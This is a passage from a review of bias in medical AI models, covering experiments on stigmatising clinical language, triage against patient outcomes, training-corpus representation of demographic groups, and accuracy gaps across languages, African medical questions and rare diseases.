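| Doubt | Still has 10/10 pain | Insists that his pain is "still a 10" |
| Blame | Sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed | Frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early |
| Maligning | Has 8–10 pain crises a year and typically needs opioids for them | Is dependent on narcotics and often in the emergency department |

Each model read notes with 0, 1, 4, 7, 14 or all 21 changes and chose one of four treatments. The researchers scored the least active treatment 0, the two intermediate options 50 and the most active 100. For the sickle cell patient, the least active option was the non-opioid painkiller ketorolac, and the most active was a large dose of the opioid hydromorphone. For the cirrhosis patient, the options ranged from a reminder to take his medicines to hospital treatment for his swelling plus a referral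 for a possible liver transplant. Huang and colleagues varied the patient's demographics to make 128 versions of each note, which gave 1,920 prompts per model for each illness.

All nine models tended to choose less active treatment after reading stigmatising notes. A single stigmatising sentence changed their decisions significantly, and adding more increased the effect. Language expressing doubt had the largest effect on treatment. Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 were the most affected, and GLM-5.0 was the least. The wording of the note influenced decisions much more than the patient's name, age, sex or race.

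This dose-response pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, since random variation would not grow steadily with the number of stigmatising phrases. It also resembles human behaviour. Huang and colleagues cite experiments in which physicians who read stigmatising notes treated patients less aggressively than physicians who read neutral ones.

It is less certain that tone alone caused the change. Several edits changed facts in the patient's history, although Huang and colleagues say that they altered only the "subjective linguistic framing". Vital signs and laboratory results did stay identical. In the sentence about oxycodone, "sometimes" became "frequently". In the neutral sickle cell note, the patient missed a refill of his regular medicine because travel had become difficult, while in the stigmatising one he was "poorly compliant" with it. The patient with cirrhosis had not drunk alcohol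 for 18 months according to the neutral note, but only "claims" this in the other.

Some of these changes could matter to a careful, unprejudiced doctor. Doubt about whether a patient has stopped drinking is relevant to a transplant, although a referral would be a good way to resolve it. The dose-response pattern does not rule this out, because notes with more stigmatising phrases also contain more altered facts. The experiment would be more convincing if it separated edits that leave the facts alone, such as changing "says" to "insists", from edits that add or remove information. The doubting phrases come closest to leaving the facts alone, and they had the largest effect on treatment, so tone probably explains a good part of the result.

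A higher treatment score isn't always better. The sickle cell patient was asleep when the model had to choose his dose, and a large opioid dose can dangerously slow a sleepy patient's breathing, even if he is used to the drug. But whichever dose was right, the model's choice should not have depended on whether the nurse wrote that he was "not tolerating" his oxygen mask or that he "refuses" it.

Active treatment fell most for patients with fibromyalgia, followed by those with obesity, cirrhosis and sickle cell disease. Huang and colleagues suggest that doubt has more influence when no laboratory result can confirm the illness. That is plausible, but the treatments differed between illnesses. A 50-point drop could mean no form for workplace adjustments in the fibromyalgia case and no transplant referral in the cirrhosis case, so the scores can't show which patients would suffer most.

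The study also had no comparison illness with little stigma, so it cannot rule out that doubting language would have the same effect in a note about a kidney stone. Patients with stigmatised illnesses may have more of this language in their records. The experiment shows that such language can lower the level of care a model recommends, but not that the name of the illness does so by itself.

The researchers also gave the models a ten-item questionnaire designed to measure clinicians' attitudes to patients, with questions about respect, empathy and the likelihood that the patient would abuse drugs or exaggerate. Scores fell sharply for every model and every illness, most of all for sickle cell disease. Huang and colleagues infer that stigmatising language damages a model's underlying representation of the patient. Their data do not support this inference, because they did not examine the models'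 internal activity. Several items also require predictions, and even an unprejudiced reader has some reason to expect another missed appointment when a note records more of them.

### Checking triage against what happened to patients

Wang and Huang's experiments had no real patient outcomes to show whether a model's choice was harmful. Jarrett and colleagues addressed this in npj Digital Medicine by using real emergency records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) announced the study, and Alexander's *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (2026) describes its method. The researchers paired patients who looked equally ill on arrival but only one of whom later deteriorated, then asked several models which should have priority. Given neutral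 clinical information, the models picked the patient who later deteriorated well over half the time.

The researchers then added one detail to that patient's summary, testing 18 kinds of detail across 221,556 comparisons. At both hospitals, describing the patient as a heavy user of the emergency department made every model more likely to prioritise the wrong patient. This label reversed a correct choice in up to 9.4% of comparisons, depending on the model and hospital, and a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Adding the patient's race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harm.

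Patient outcomes strengthen the evidence of bias because they don't depend on the judgment of a panel of physicians, who may share the prejudice being tested. They also show the direction of the error. When a model changes its choice in this experiment, it stops choosing a patient who was about to get worse. Most earlier triage tests could show only that two answers differed, or that a model disagreed with nurses whose ratings might have been unfair.

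The relevance objection still applies. Suppose frequent visitors deteriorate half as often as other patients who look equally ill. A model that gave them lower priority would then be right more often than wrong. But if the label appears only on patients who deteriorated, the test will record only the model's mistakes. A fuller test would also put the label on patients who remained stable, and check hospital records to see whether frequent visitors deteriorate less often.

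A comparison of wording partly answers the objection. The researchers described the same idea in neutral and stigmatising terms, and the stigmatising terms always caused more harmful changes, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. If a frequent visitor's history were only useful evidence about risk, a neutral description of it should have had about the same effect. The answer is partial because two phrases rarely carry exactly the same information. One neutral description was of an established patient with multiple chronic conditions, which can themselves be a reason for concern.

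The null result for race, language and insurance also suggests that the harm was not just a side effect of adding words to a summary. This result does not contradict the studies that found racial differences in triage, since those tested other models and counted changes in either direction, harmful or not. Jarrett and colleagues found large differences between models, so a model outside their study could still disadvantage patients by race.

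The percentages do not directly measure harm in a hospital. A triage nurse ranks a whole waiting room, where moving down one place might delay a patient by two minutes or two hours. The outcomes are also an imperfect measure of who needed care first. A patient may have remained stable because staff treated him quickly, and he would then appear in the records as the less urgent of the pair.

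## Representation bias: how training text shapes medical beliefs

According to several explanations, the biased answers in earlier tests come from the training text, which may contain too many records of unequal care or too few examples of slowly developing emergencies. A few developers have published their pretraining corpora, which lets researchers check these explanations. Their results only partly support the idea that a model learns who gets a disease from how often the corpus mentions each group.

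### Four meanings of underrepresentation

"Underrepresented" can mean that a corpus rarely mentions something. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) searched for hospital shorthand in Dolma, a public corpus of 2.3 trillion tokens. The abbreviation AVSS ("afebrile, vital signs stable") appears 10,766 times in a collection of American discharge notes, but they estimated that only 12 documents in Dolma use it in that sense. Models tended to explain an abbreviation correctly more often if it was common in their training corpus. *Fact or Guesswork?* (2025) attributes many medical errors to terms that are rare in the research literature. Accuracy was only 41% for signs and symptoms, but these may also be hard because one symptom can belong to dozens of diseases.

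A group can also make up a smaller share of the training text than of the population. It may still be mentioned millions of times, so a model can learn a good deal about it and yet treat it as unusual.

Frequent mentions of a topic or group can still be inaccurate or biased. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal found that some documents in the public corpora support debunked claims, such as a link between vaccines and autism, and that models can repeat these claims. *Algorithmic Bias, Generalist Models, and Clinical Medicine* (2023) describes a hypothetical program that predicts violence from medical notes. If staff use more negative language about Black patients, the program may overestimate these patients' risk even when the notes include them in the right proportion.

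The research behind the text may also have left a group out. If a drug trial enrolled nobody over 75, articles about it contain no direct evidence on how the drug works in 80-year-olds, and adding more of them to the corpus would not help.

Too many mentions of a group alongside one disease can also distort a model's output. If most text about gay men's health concerned HIV, a chatbot might raise HIV with a gay man who had an ordinary winter fever. Even an accurate association, such as the one between lupus and women, can cause errors if a model exaggerates it.

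### From word counts to an estimate

Suppose a country has two groups, A and B, and a disease is twice as common in B. The numbers below are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 80% | 20% |
| Share of the group with the disease | 1% | 2% |
| Passages about a patient with the disease | 600 | 300 |
| Those passages that name the patient's group | 60 | 180 |
| Passages about any disease that name the group | 2,000 | 6,000 |

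Group A has two thirds of the patients, so 600 of the 900 passages are about A patients and 300 are about B patients. But writers treat A as the default and name it in only 10% of the passages about A patients, while they name B in 60% of the passages about B patients. A model learning to complete "Patients with this disease are usually…" therefore trains on 240 passages that name a group, and 180 of them (75%) name B, although B has only 33% of the patients.

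In the same counts, the disease accounts for 3% of all medical passages that name A (60 of 2,000) and 3% of those that name B (180 of 6,000). A model completing "Patients from group B usually have…" would therefore learn that the disease is no more typical of B than of A, although a person in B is twice as likely to have it. This happens even though the corpus exaggerates B's share of the patients.

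Counts can also affect a diagnosis. Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Clues*, built a simple program that chooses between diseases using only counts from a corpus. For each disease d it calculates

score(d) = C(d)/N × the product, over all clues, of C(d, clue)/C(d).

C(d) is the number of times the disease appears in the corpus, C(d, clue) is the number of times it appears near the clue, and N is the size of the corpus. If the patient's group were one of the clues, group B would contribute a factor of 180/900, or 0.2, for the disease in the table. For a second disease with B named in 45 of 900 passages, the factor would be 0.05. The label "B" would then multiply the odds of the first disease relative to the second by four, whatever the symptoms.

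On 719 exam questions with five options each, the program scored 46.7% using counts from Dolma. OLMo, a small open-weight model trained on Dolma, scored 44.1%. Counts therefore contain enough information to match a small model's score, but OLMo does not seem to work just by counting, because the two often got different questions right. Both were right on 24.8% of the questions, not much more than the 20.6% expected if their successes were unrelated.

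### Cross-Care

*Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) compared The Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of English text, with models trained on it and with real disease rates. Two physicians compiled lists of words for 89 diseases, six racial or ethnic groups and three genders. A program then counted how often disease words appeared near group words, using a window of 250 tokens in the main analysis.

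The researchers then put every combination of disease and group into ten sentence templates, such as "[disease] is more common in [group] patients". For each disease, they averaged each model's raw sentence scores over the templates and used the averages to rank the groups. The Pythia and Mamba models were trained only on The Pile, while others, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, were trained on other text.

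The researchers had consistent American figures for the real rates of only 15 of the 89 diseases, and even these have gaps. The rate of chronic kidney disease among Indigenous people is listed as 0 per 10,000, which almost certainly means the figure is missing, but it still ranks them last for the disease.

To compare two rankings, Chen and colleagues used Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs of groups in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

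The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 on average for unrelated ones. The diabetes figures are an example. Their second row, which is not in the paper, gives each count divided by the group's percentage share of the American population.

| Diabetes | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Indigenous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions in The Pile | 129,358 | 73,293 | 24,370 | 28,723 | 13,062 |
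| Mentions per 1% of population | 2,200 | 6,100 | 1,300 | 4,900 | 19,200 |
| Real cases per 10,000 people | 860 | 1,310 | 1,320 | 1,140 | 2,350 |
| Rank given by Llama 3 70B | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Llama 3 put only two of the ten pairs of groups in the same order as the real rates, so τ is (2 − 8)/10, or −0.6.

Across all the models and languages tested, τ against real rates never exceeded 0.35, and the median was −0.05. The Pythia and Mamba models usually matched The Pile's counts better than they matched real rates, especially for gender. But the match with the corpus was generally poor for race, and for gender it tended to weaken in larger models. It was also no better for diseases with more mentions, although one might expect it to be if counts were the main influence.

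The poor match between the Pile's counts and real disease rates is less informative than it looks, because the counts depend on the size of each group and the rates do not. For diabetes, the rank correlation (τ) between raw counts and real rates is −0.8, but it becomes +0.4 when the counts are divided by each group's share of the population. Indigenous people rank last by raw count but first after this adjustment, and they also rank first in real rates. The order of the groups by raw count was also nearly the same for all 15 diseases, so it mostly reflects how often the text mentions each group in any context.

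The models' rankings have a similar problem. In English, Llama 3 70B ranked Asian patients first for all 89 diseases, which probably reflects how well the word "Asian" fits the templates more than anything about the diseases. For gender, several models got a τ of exactly 0.20. A model would get the same score by always answering "male", because men have the higher rate in nine of the 15 diseases. A better measure would subtract the score each group word gets in similar sentences that name no disease.

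The counts also include errors because the program could not distinguish a white patient from a white blood cell. Software that might have done so was too slow for a corpus of this size.

### Tuning in four languages

Chen and colleagues also tested whether tuning corrected the rankings. The table shows the number of diseases, out of 89, for which each version of Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, ranked Black patients first. Each version ranked White patients first for the rest.

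| Version | English | Chinese | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 51 | 1 | 51 | 0 |
| Tuned on English conversations | 2 | 0 | 47 | 0 |
| Tuned on English preference ratings | 6 | 0 | 57 | 0 |
| Developer's own tuned version | 62 | 89 | 82 | 0 |
| Further trained on medical text | 74 | 30 | 89 | 0 |

Tuning on the English conversations almost reversed the ranking in English but had little effect in the other languages. Chen and colleagues infer that tuning mostly changes answers in the language of the tuning data, and that the pretraining text matters more. The developer's own tuned version changed most in Chinese, but the company has not disclosed its tuning data, so it is unclear whether this is an exception.

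None of the versions came close to the real rates. Further training on English medical text also changed the Spanish and Chinese rankings without making them accurate. Tuning on human feedback could strengthen an existing skew. Llama 2 70B ranked Black patients first for 70 diseases in English before tuning, and its chat version did so for 86. Chen and colleagues write that every tuning method reduced this preference, but their own figures contradict that claim.

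### The companion study of 18 diseases

In *Seeds of Stereotypes*, Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024) searched RedPajama, a public imitation of the training data for the first Llama models. They looked for racial and gender terms in a 100-word window around each mention of 18 diseases, the same ones Zack and colleagues had used to test the demographics of the patients GPT-4 invents. About 43% of mentions had a gender term in the window, but only 8% had a racial one.

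| Group | Share of racial mentions | Share of American population |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 45.7% | 12.1% |
| White | 37.7% | 57.8% |
| Hispanic | 7.9% | 18.7% |
| Asian | 5.6% | 5.9% |
| Native American | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Pacific Islander | 0.9% | 0.2% |

The population is an imperfect standard because several of the 18 diseases, such as sarcoidosis, are more common in Black Americans. So Hansen and colleagues also compared the mentions with real patients for each disease. They still found too many mentions of Black people for every disease except hepatitis B. One explanation they suggest is that writers treat white as the default and mention a patient's race only when it differs, as with group A in the invented example. Another is that "black" can also refer to a colour, although "white" can too.

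In The Pile, by contrast, white people had the most mentions for 87 of the 89 diseases. The two studies share several researchers but used different corpora, diseases and word lists. A claim that "the internet" overrepresents one group in medical text is therefore incomplete without the text and words it is based on.

Hansen and colleagues also found mixed evidence that how often text mentions a group alongside a disease determines a model's output. Black people were only slightly overrepresented in text about high blood pressure but hugely overrepresented among the patients GPT-4 invented with the condition. Hispanic people were underrepresented in text about tuberculosis but overrepresented among the invented patients. GPT-4 may have learned the link through an intermediate idea, such as poverty. It may also have learned from different text than the researchers studied, which they could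 not check because OpenAI has not published its corpus.

### Newer models and population statistics

Later models also do badly when researchers ask for rates directly. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) tested models against ten sets of American statistics, including national surveys of diabetes, asthma and blood pressure. A typical question was how likely diabetes is in a 45-year-old non-smoking woman with a body mass index of 29. A score of 100 meant the model's answers were statistically indistinguishable from the real figures, and 0 meant they were no better than an uninformed guess.

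When models had to state a probability, the best open-weight model scored an average of 41 on questions about one characteristic and 33 on questions that combined several. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better than the open-weight models on a subset of the combined questions. But giving the national average every time, regardless of the person's characteristics, would have scored 46 on that subset. Measured against this baseline, all the models would have scored close to 0, which means their answers reflected little of how rates differ between groups.

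Web search did not help GPT-4.1 on 11 sets of questions where it had scored 0. Instruction tuning made some models better and others worse. The scores also cover income, crime and education, and the models tested are no longer the newest, so the scores are only a rough guide to how well current chatbots answer questions about disease.

### Whether the text causes the bias

A correlation between word counts and a model's answers does not prove that one causes the other. High blood pressure is more common among Black Americans, which can influence both the corpus and the people who rate answers during tuning. Diseases that are mentioned often also tend to have better textbooks and more exam questions.

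An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would take a partly trained model and the next batch of its training text, then make a second version of the batch, changing only the patients' race in passages about one disease. They would train a copy of the model on each version and repeat both runs several times. If the patients the models generated or the way they ranked diagnoses differed more between versions than between repeated runs on the same version, the edited words would be a cause.

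Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, did almost exactly this, but for occupations instead of diseases. They used two sizes of OLMo 2, whose developers published the training text and partly trained versions of the models. The models were better at working out which person a pronoun referred to when the sentence fitted a stereotype about men's and women's jobs. The researchers found documents that mentioned the relevant jobs, swapped the pronouns that fitted the stereotype for those of the other sex, and repeated that stretch of training with the edited text. The difference in accuracy between sentences that fitted the stereotype and those that didn't shrank in both models.

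They also tested facts, such as which city is the capital of France. Replacing documents that mentioned both the country and the city made the models less likely to learn the fact, but accuracy remained 31 to 67 percentage points above what a model would get by always choosing the most common answer. The learning stopped completely only when they replaced every document that mentioned either the country or the city, up to 44% of the batch. Documents that mention two things together are therefore one cause of what a model learns, but not the only one. The experiment covered short stretches of early training, so it does not show how much of the effect would remain in a finished chatbot.

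In the closest medical experiment, *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025) trained nine small models from scratch, one for each combination of three designs and three corpora. One corpus was mostly medical research, and the other two were general web text. All nine models had the same amount of training text. The researchers gave the models cases of patients in pain, with and without a demographic label, and counted how many drugs became significantly more or less likely with the label.

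The models' recommendations clearly differed by training corpus. Those trained on medical text tended to recommend more pain relief for patients labelled "Black" or "Asian", while those trained on web text tended to recommend less. For elderly patients, models trained on medical text recommended fewer opioids, while those trained on web text generally recommended more pain relief. Model design also had an effect, as a Llama-type model trained on one web corpus recommended more opioids for every ethnic group except Asian patients, unlike the other models trained on the same text.

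It is still unclear what in the text caused these differences, because the corpora differ in style, subject and quality as well as in how they portray patients. Maslenkova and colleagues describe only one model per combination, and Nadkarni and colleagues found that identical training runs gave somewhat different results, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The models had fewer than 180 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of the models hospitals use.

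Neither experiment changed what the text implies about who gets a disease, and no published study seems to have done so. Cost is one obstacle. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) notes that retraining a model for every candidate mix of text is often infeasible. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) proposes very small models as a cheap substitute and finds that their training corpus can produce biases similar to those of an older, larger model. But that corpus mentions Black and Muslim people far less often, so it may be poorly suited to studying race.

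### A bias in its own right or a cause of the others

One view is that representation bias is only a cause of other biases. On this view, a skewed corpus harms nobody until it leads a model to give worse advice, which can then be classed as demographic or medical-condition bias. Counting the corpus as a further bias would report the same fault twice. Hansen and colleagues support part of this view when they argue that there is no ideal distribution of mentions. For example, a corpus that matched the population exactly would contain very little about Pacific Islanders. They would judge the text by the model's purpose and by how the text affects the model's output.

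The weak link between corpus and output is another reason to judge a model by its output rather than only count words in its training text. The corpus mentioned Hispanic people too rarely in connection with tuberculosis, yet GPT-4 generated too many Hispanic patients with the disease. Counting words would also fail to reveal the unfairness of the hypothetical violence program, which would remain even with a perfectly proportioned set of notes.

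Representation bias is arguably a separate category because it covers patients whom the other two definitions miss. A chatbot that gives everyone with a rare disease the same incomplete answer shows no demographic bias, and it shows no medical-condition bias either if it is as cautious about that disease as about others. Those patients are still worse off because too little has been written about their disease.

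The second view is more convincing for that kind of case, and the first for differences between groups. In the earlier example of Lyme disease on dark skin, the demographic bias is the harm and the training text is only its cause. On either view, representation bias is harder to prove than demographic bias, because proving it requires evidence about the training text as well as the answer. Outsiders can't get that evidence for GPT-4 and most other commercial models, because the developers keep that text secret.

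## Representation bias: languages, regions and rare diseases with little text

Researchers can test a model on subjects that people have written little about, even without access to its training text. They have used questions in languages with few written sources, questions from African medical schools, and questions about diseases that affect only a handful of patients. Models usually do worse on these tests, though the best models of 2026 have nearly closed some of the gaps.

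### The same question in different languages

*Better to Ask in English* (Jin, Chandra and colleagues, 2023) put 2,070 health questions to GPT-3.5 in English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi, and compared its answers with reference answers from medical sources. GPT-3.5 contradicted the reference answer 11 times in English, 29 times in Spanish, 66 times in Chinese and 111 times in Hindi. Contradictions were uncommon even in Hindi, at about 5% of answers, but ten times as frequent as in English. GPT-3.5's answer was fuller and more appropriate than the reference for 90% of the English questions and 54% of the Hindi ones.

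GPT-3.5 also graded the answers. Medical experts who checked a sample agreed with 94% of its English grades and 84% of its Hindi grades, but only one expert checked the Hindi. Hindi is among the world's most widely spoken languages, so models can give worse answers even in a language with many speakers.

*HealMed* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models more carefully. Two medical experts reviewed every translated item, because a bad translation can make a question harder. The test has 1,000 items in each of nine languages. Fourteen models answered the 600 items with fixed answers, which were exam questions and problems about whether one medical statement follows from another. Average accuracy was 2 to 4 percentage points lower than in English for German, Spanish and Portuguese, about 6 points lower for Japanese, Chinese and Thai, 15.4 points lower for Swahili and 28.9 points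 lower for Zulu.

These averages hide large differences between models. The table gives the share of correct answers on one set of 75 exam questions.

| Model | English | Thai | Swahili | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | 92% | 89% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93% | 87% | 92% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79% | 84% | 64% | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 85% | 84% | 76% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 80% | 51% | 20% |
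| MedGemma-27B | 84% | 81% | 65% | 15% |

The shortage of Zulu text made no visible difference to GPT-5.4's performance on these questions. Across all 600 items, the five proprietary models were only 1.9 to 5.5 points less accurate in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the other six languages. The open-weight models, which some hospitals prefer, did much worse. MedGemma's results show that medical training did not solve the problem.

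Qwen2.5 could answer most of these questions in English, so it failed in Zulu because it could not apply its medical knowledge to questions in that language. The results in Thai suggest how a model can overcome this problem. *HealMed* classes Thai as a lower-resource language, yet the models did about as well in it as in Japanese and Chinese. When the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1 answered Thai questions, all seven of its visible reasoning traces were mainly in English. Seven traces are very few, but they fit the idea that a model needs only enough Thai to connect the question with what it learned from English text.

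Ten of the models also answered 400 open-ended questions. GPT-5.4 again did as well in the lower-resource languages as in the others, while all eight open-weight models did worse in the lower-resource languages. Across the ten models, 10% of answers in English scored below 3 out of 5, compared with 47% in Swahili and 60% in Zulu. Most of the problems were with medical terms and fluency, and 31% of the Zulu answers were in the wrong language or mixed two languages.

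The scores for Swahili and Zulu are uncertain because a language model graded the answers. The researchers compared its grades with those of medical experts only in Chinese, Japanese and Thai, and in Japanese the two hardly agreed. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) offers some reassurance from a test with general questions. Answers written in English and translated into Hindi scored higher than answers written in Hindi and translated into English, so the grader in that test was not just marking down anything in Hindi.

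Other languages have even less text than Zulu. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, tested 56 models in 12 languages and found that Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu were difficult for all of them. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) also found the weakest results in Wolof, on general tasks. *HealMed* did not include Wolof or Yoruba, so GPT-5.4's good results in Zulu may not extend to them. However, *M-GATE* (2026) found that the average translation score for low-resource languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51 over successive model releases. The best recent models reach about 0.74, compared with an average of 0.85 for high-resource languages.

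Yang and colleagues suggest three causes for the gap: less text of any kind, less medical text, and software that splits words in some languages into more fragments. When they trained a small Qwen model further on medical questions in all 12 languages, its average accuracy rose from 43.8% to 62.2%, so a shortage of text was probably part of the problem. Accuracy also rose in English, however, so some of the gain must have come from practice with that type of question.

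Letting a model search for documents may help speakers of these languages less than English speakers. In *AfrIFact* (2026), one search program scored 0.63 (1 is a perfect ranking) when it looked for health documents in English and averaged 0.42 in ten African languages.

### Pain records in four languages

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PAINT*, collected 20,758 exam questions and clinical records in English, Spanish, Portuguese and Japanese. They tested whether models could tell if a text mentioned pain and if the patient was in pain. The answers differ for a note such as "She has no pain". On the exam questions, GPT-5 scored between 0.89 and 0.99 in every language, where 1 is perfect. It scored highest in Japanese and lowest in Portuguese, so English had no special advantage. However, the questions in each language came from a different country's exam, and the Japanese ones may have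 been clearer.

On harder exam questions, where three smaller models disagreed, GPT-5's score for identifying whether the patient was in pain fell to between 0.63 and 0.73. A model that gets this wrong could recommend the wrong treatment in any language.

*PAINT* can't show how scarcity affects advice, because it tests only reading and all four languages have plenty of text. It could help researchers repeat the pain audits outside English, but a vignette that begins "a Black man" or "a white man", as an ordinary American record might, could look odd in Spain. The models found the patient's ethnicity in about 90% of American intensive-care notes but only 2% of Spanish cancer reports, although clinicians did not check this item.

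### Questions from African medical schools

Medical text about a region can be scarce even when its doctors write in English. For *AfriMed-QA*, Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues (2024) gathered 15,275 questions in English from contributors at more than 60 medical schools in 16 African countries, and tested 30 models. The best, GPT-4o, answered 79% of the experts' multiple-choice questions correctly, about 9 points less than it scored on American licensing questions. The gap was about 6 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 16 for the very small Gemma 2B.

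Olatunji and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how medicine works from place to place, such as disease patterns. Suppose malaria causes 20% of three-day fevers among children in one rural district and 0.1% in Boston. Under the 1% threshold from the earlier example of equal harm, the rural child needs a test today and the Boston child can wait. A chatbot that gave both families the Boston advice would endanger the rural child, even if the advice would be correct in an American textbook.

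Drug supplies and equipment also matter. A recommendation to get a CT scan is little use to a nurse whose nearest scanner is 300 kilometres away, and she may need to know which signs justify the journey. Guidelines differ too. Olatunji and colleagues note that some communities give vaccines such as the one against human papillomavirus (HPV) earlier or later than other communities do because of access problems. Patients with cancer also tend to seek care later than those in Western countries, which changes what a doctor should do at the first visit.

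These explanations are plausible, but the scores do not confirm them. Models did better on questions that named an African place than on the experts' questions or on those that named no African place. If local content caused the errors, one would expect the opposite. Trainees wrote most of the questions with place names, so these may have been easier. The mix of specialties also affected the scores, since many of the South African questions were about children's medicine, in which the models did poorly. To learn whether the African set is harder in general, researchers would need to give both sets to the same doctors. The models are from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the gap may have changed.

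*Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025) tested models on a Japanese translation of HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations with grading rubrics. GPT-4.1 scored 0.479 in English and 0.446 in Japanese. LLM-jp-3.1, an open-source Japanese model, scored −0.062, so a focus on the local language does not make up for a weak model. Because translating a question leaves the expected answer unchanged, an answer can match the rubric and still be wrong for a patient in Japan, so the researchers also sorted the conversations by whether they suited Japanese healthcare.

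*HealMed* translates existing questions, so it has the same limitation. GPT-5.4's score in Zulu shows that the model can answer standard exam questions in that language, but not that its advice suits a clinic in rural South Africa. Yang and colleagues also treat regional disease patterns and social context as separate from language.

### Lack of knowledge and lack of local fit

A chatbot that gives poor advice about a child's fever in Uganda may have learned too little about malaria there, or it may have learned enough but answered as if the child lived in the United States.

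A tester can distinguish wrong assumptions about location from missing knowledge by asking the same question in three ways: without a location, with the location, and with both the location and the local guideline. Suppose the chatbot's advice is right in 40% of cases without a location, 85% with one and 95% with the guideline as well. Most of its errors then came from a wrong assumption about where the child lived. Missing knowledge accounts for about ten percentage points, and the last five have some other cause, such as poor reasoning. If naming the location had made no difference but adding the guideline had raised the score to 95%, missing knowledge would be the better explanation.

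### Accuracy as diseases become rarer

Rare diseases are a more direct test of missing knowledge. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that studied Chinese hospitals, used 2,000 records of real patients with confirmed diagnoses. They gave each model each patient's findings, such as seizures or short stature, and asked for the five most likely diseases. For diseases that affect at least 1 person in 100,000, eight small open-weight models ranked the correct disease first in about 40% of cases. The table shows the results for rarer diseases.

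| System | Correct disease ranked first |
|---|---|
| Eight small open-weight models | 4.6% at most |
| Five medical models | 7.6% at most |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning | 22.4% |
| Program that matches findings to disease profiles | 25.6% |

The fall is smaller, between twofold and sixfold, when diseases rather than patients are weighted equally. Reasoning also helps less than it appears to, adding only 1.9 points on the 849 cases that DeepSeek answered both with and without it. The matching program's lead over DeepSeek could be due to chance.

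One might hope that a weak model could at least answer only when it is confident. If a model is right in a share p of all cases and answers only a share c of them, then

accuracy on the answered cases ≤ p/c.

If a model is right in 4.6% of cases and answers only the 10% it is most confident about, its accuracy on those cases can therefore be at most 46%, even if its confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. The small models can't reach 50% accuracy this way, but DeepSeek could in principle, because it gets enough cases right.

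A disease that is rare in the population is not necessarily rare in text. When Jiang and colleagues compared diseases that appear about equally often in text, the gap in accuracy remained, but they had too few matched pairs to rule out the amount of text as the cause. Some very rare diseases may be hard for models because their signs are vague.

Better evidence that text matters comes from MINT, a model trained further on rare-disease cases. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, a review by Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026), reports that MINT put the right disease first in 47.6% of cases when that training had included the disease and 7.0% when it had not. For diseases left out of the training, a model that could look up documents did better than MINT, but still put the right one first in only 13.8% of cases.

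### How far the gap has closed

Nguyen and colleagues combined 15 studies covering 39,529 cases. Models used alone ranked the correct rare disease first in 35.4% of cases, compared with 52.5% for systems with document retrieval, several reasoning steps or special training. In the four papers that tested both types of system on the same cases, the gain ranged from 4.5 to 36 points.

The choice of test cases mattered even more. Pooled accuracy was 52.0% on the RareBench collection, where 29% of the diseases affect fewer than one person in a million, and 21.7% on the Phenopacket Store, where 53% do. Rarity can't fully explain the gap, because the models did much worse on a third collection with about the same share of such diseases as RareBench.

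All the results in the review are at high risk of bias, usually because the test cases may have been in the models' training text. This is a particular problem for diseases with little published text, since a model that learned from the only report of a disease can recognise the patient in that report and still miss the next patient who has it. *MIMIC-RD* (2026), which drew its rare-disease cases from real hospital notes, found far worse performance than earlier work had reported.

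Average scores can also hide poor performance on the rarest diseases. *Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale* (2025) notes that about 100 diseases account for 80% of rare-disease diagnoses, though one list has more than 10,000 rare diseases. A system that learned only those 100 could look excellent in a typical clinic but be useless to patients with any of the others.

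### Comparison with the care otherwise available

Rare diseases are hard for doctors to diagnose too, so comparing a chatbot's accuracy on rare diseases with its accuracy on common ones may seem unfair. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that patients wait an average of 6.2 years for a confirmed diagnosis. A list of five diseases that includes the right one a quarter of the time could be valuable to a patient still waiting.

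Chen and colleagues tested this argument with RaDaR, an open-weight model trained on 49,170 published cases and 104,666 invented ones. They randomly assigned 84 physicians from 28 Chinese hospitals to diagnose five cases each, using either internet search alone or internet search and RaDaR. Among the 76 who finished, accuracy was on average 21.4 percentage points higher with RaDaR. Internet search is the right comparison because many doctors would otherwise use it. However, the study measured diagnoses of written cases, not what happened to patients.

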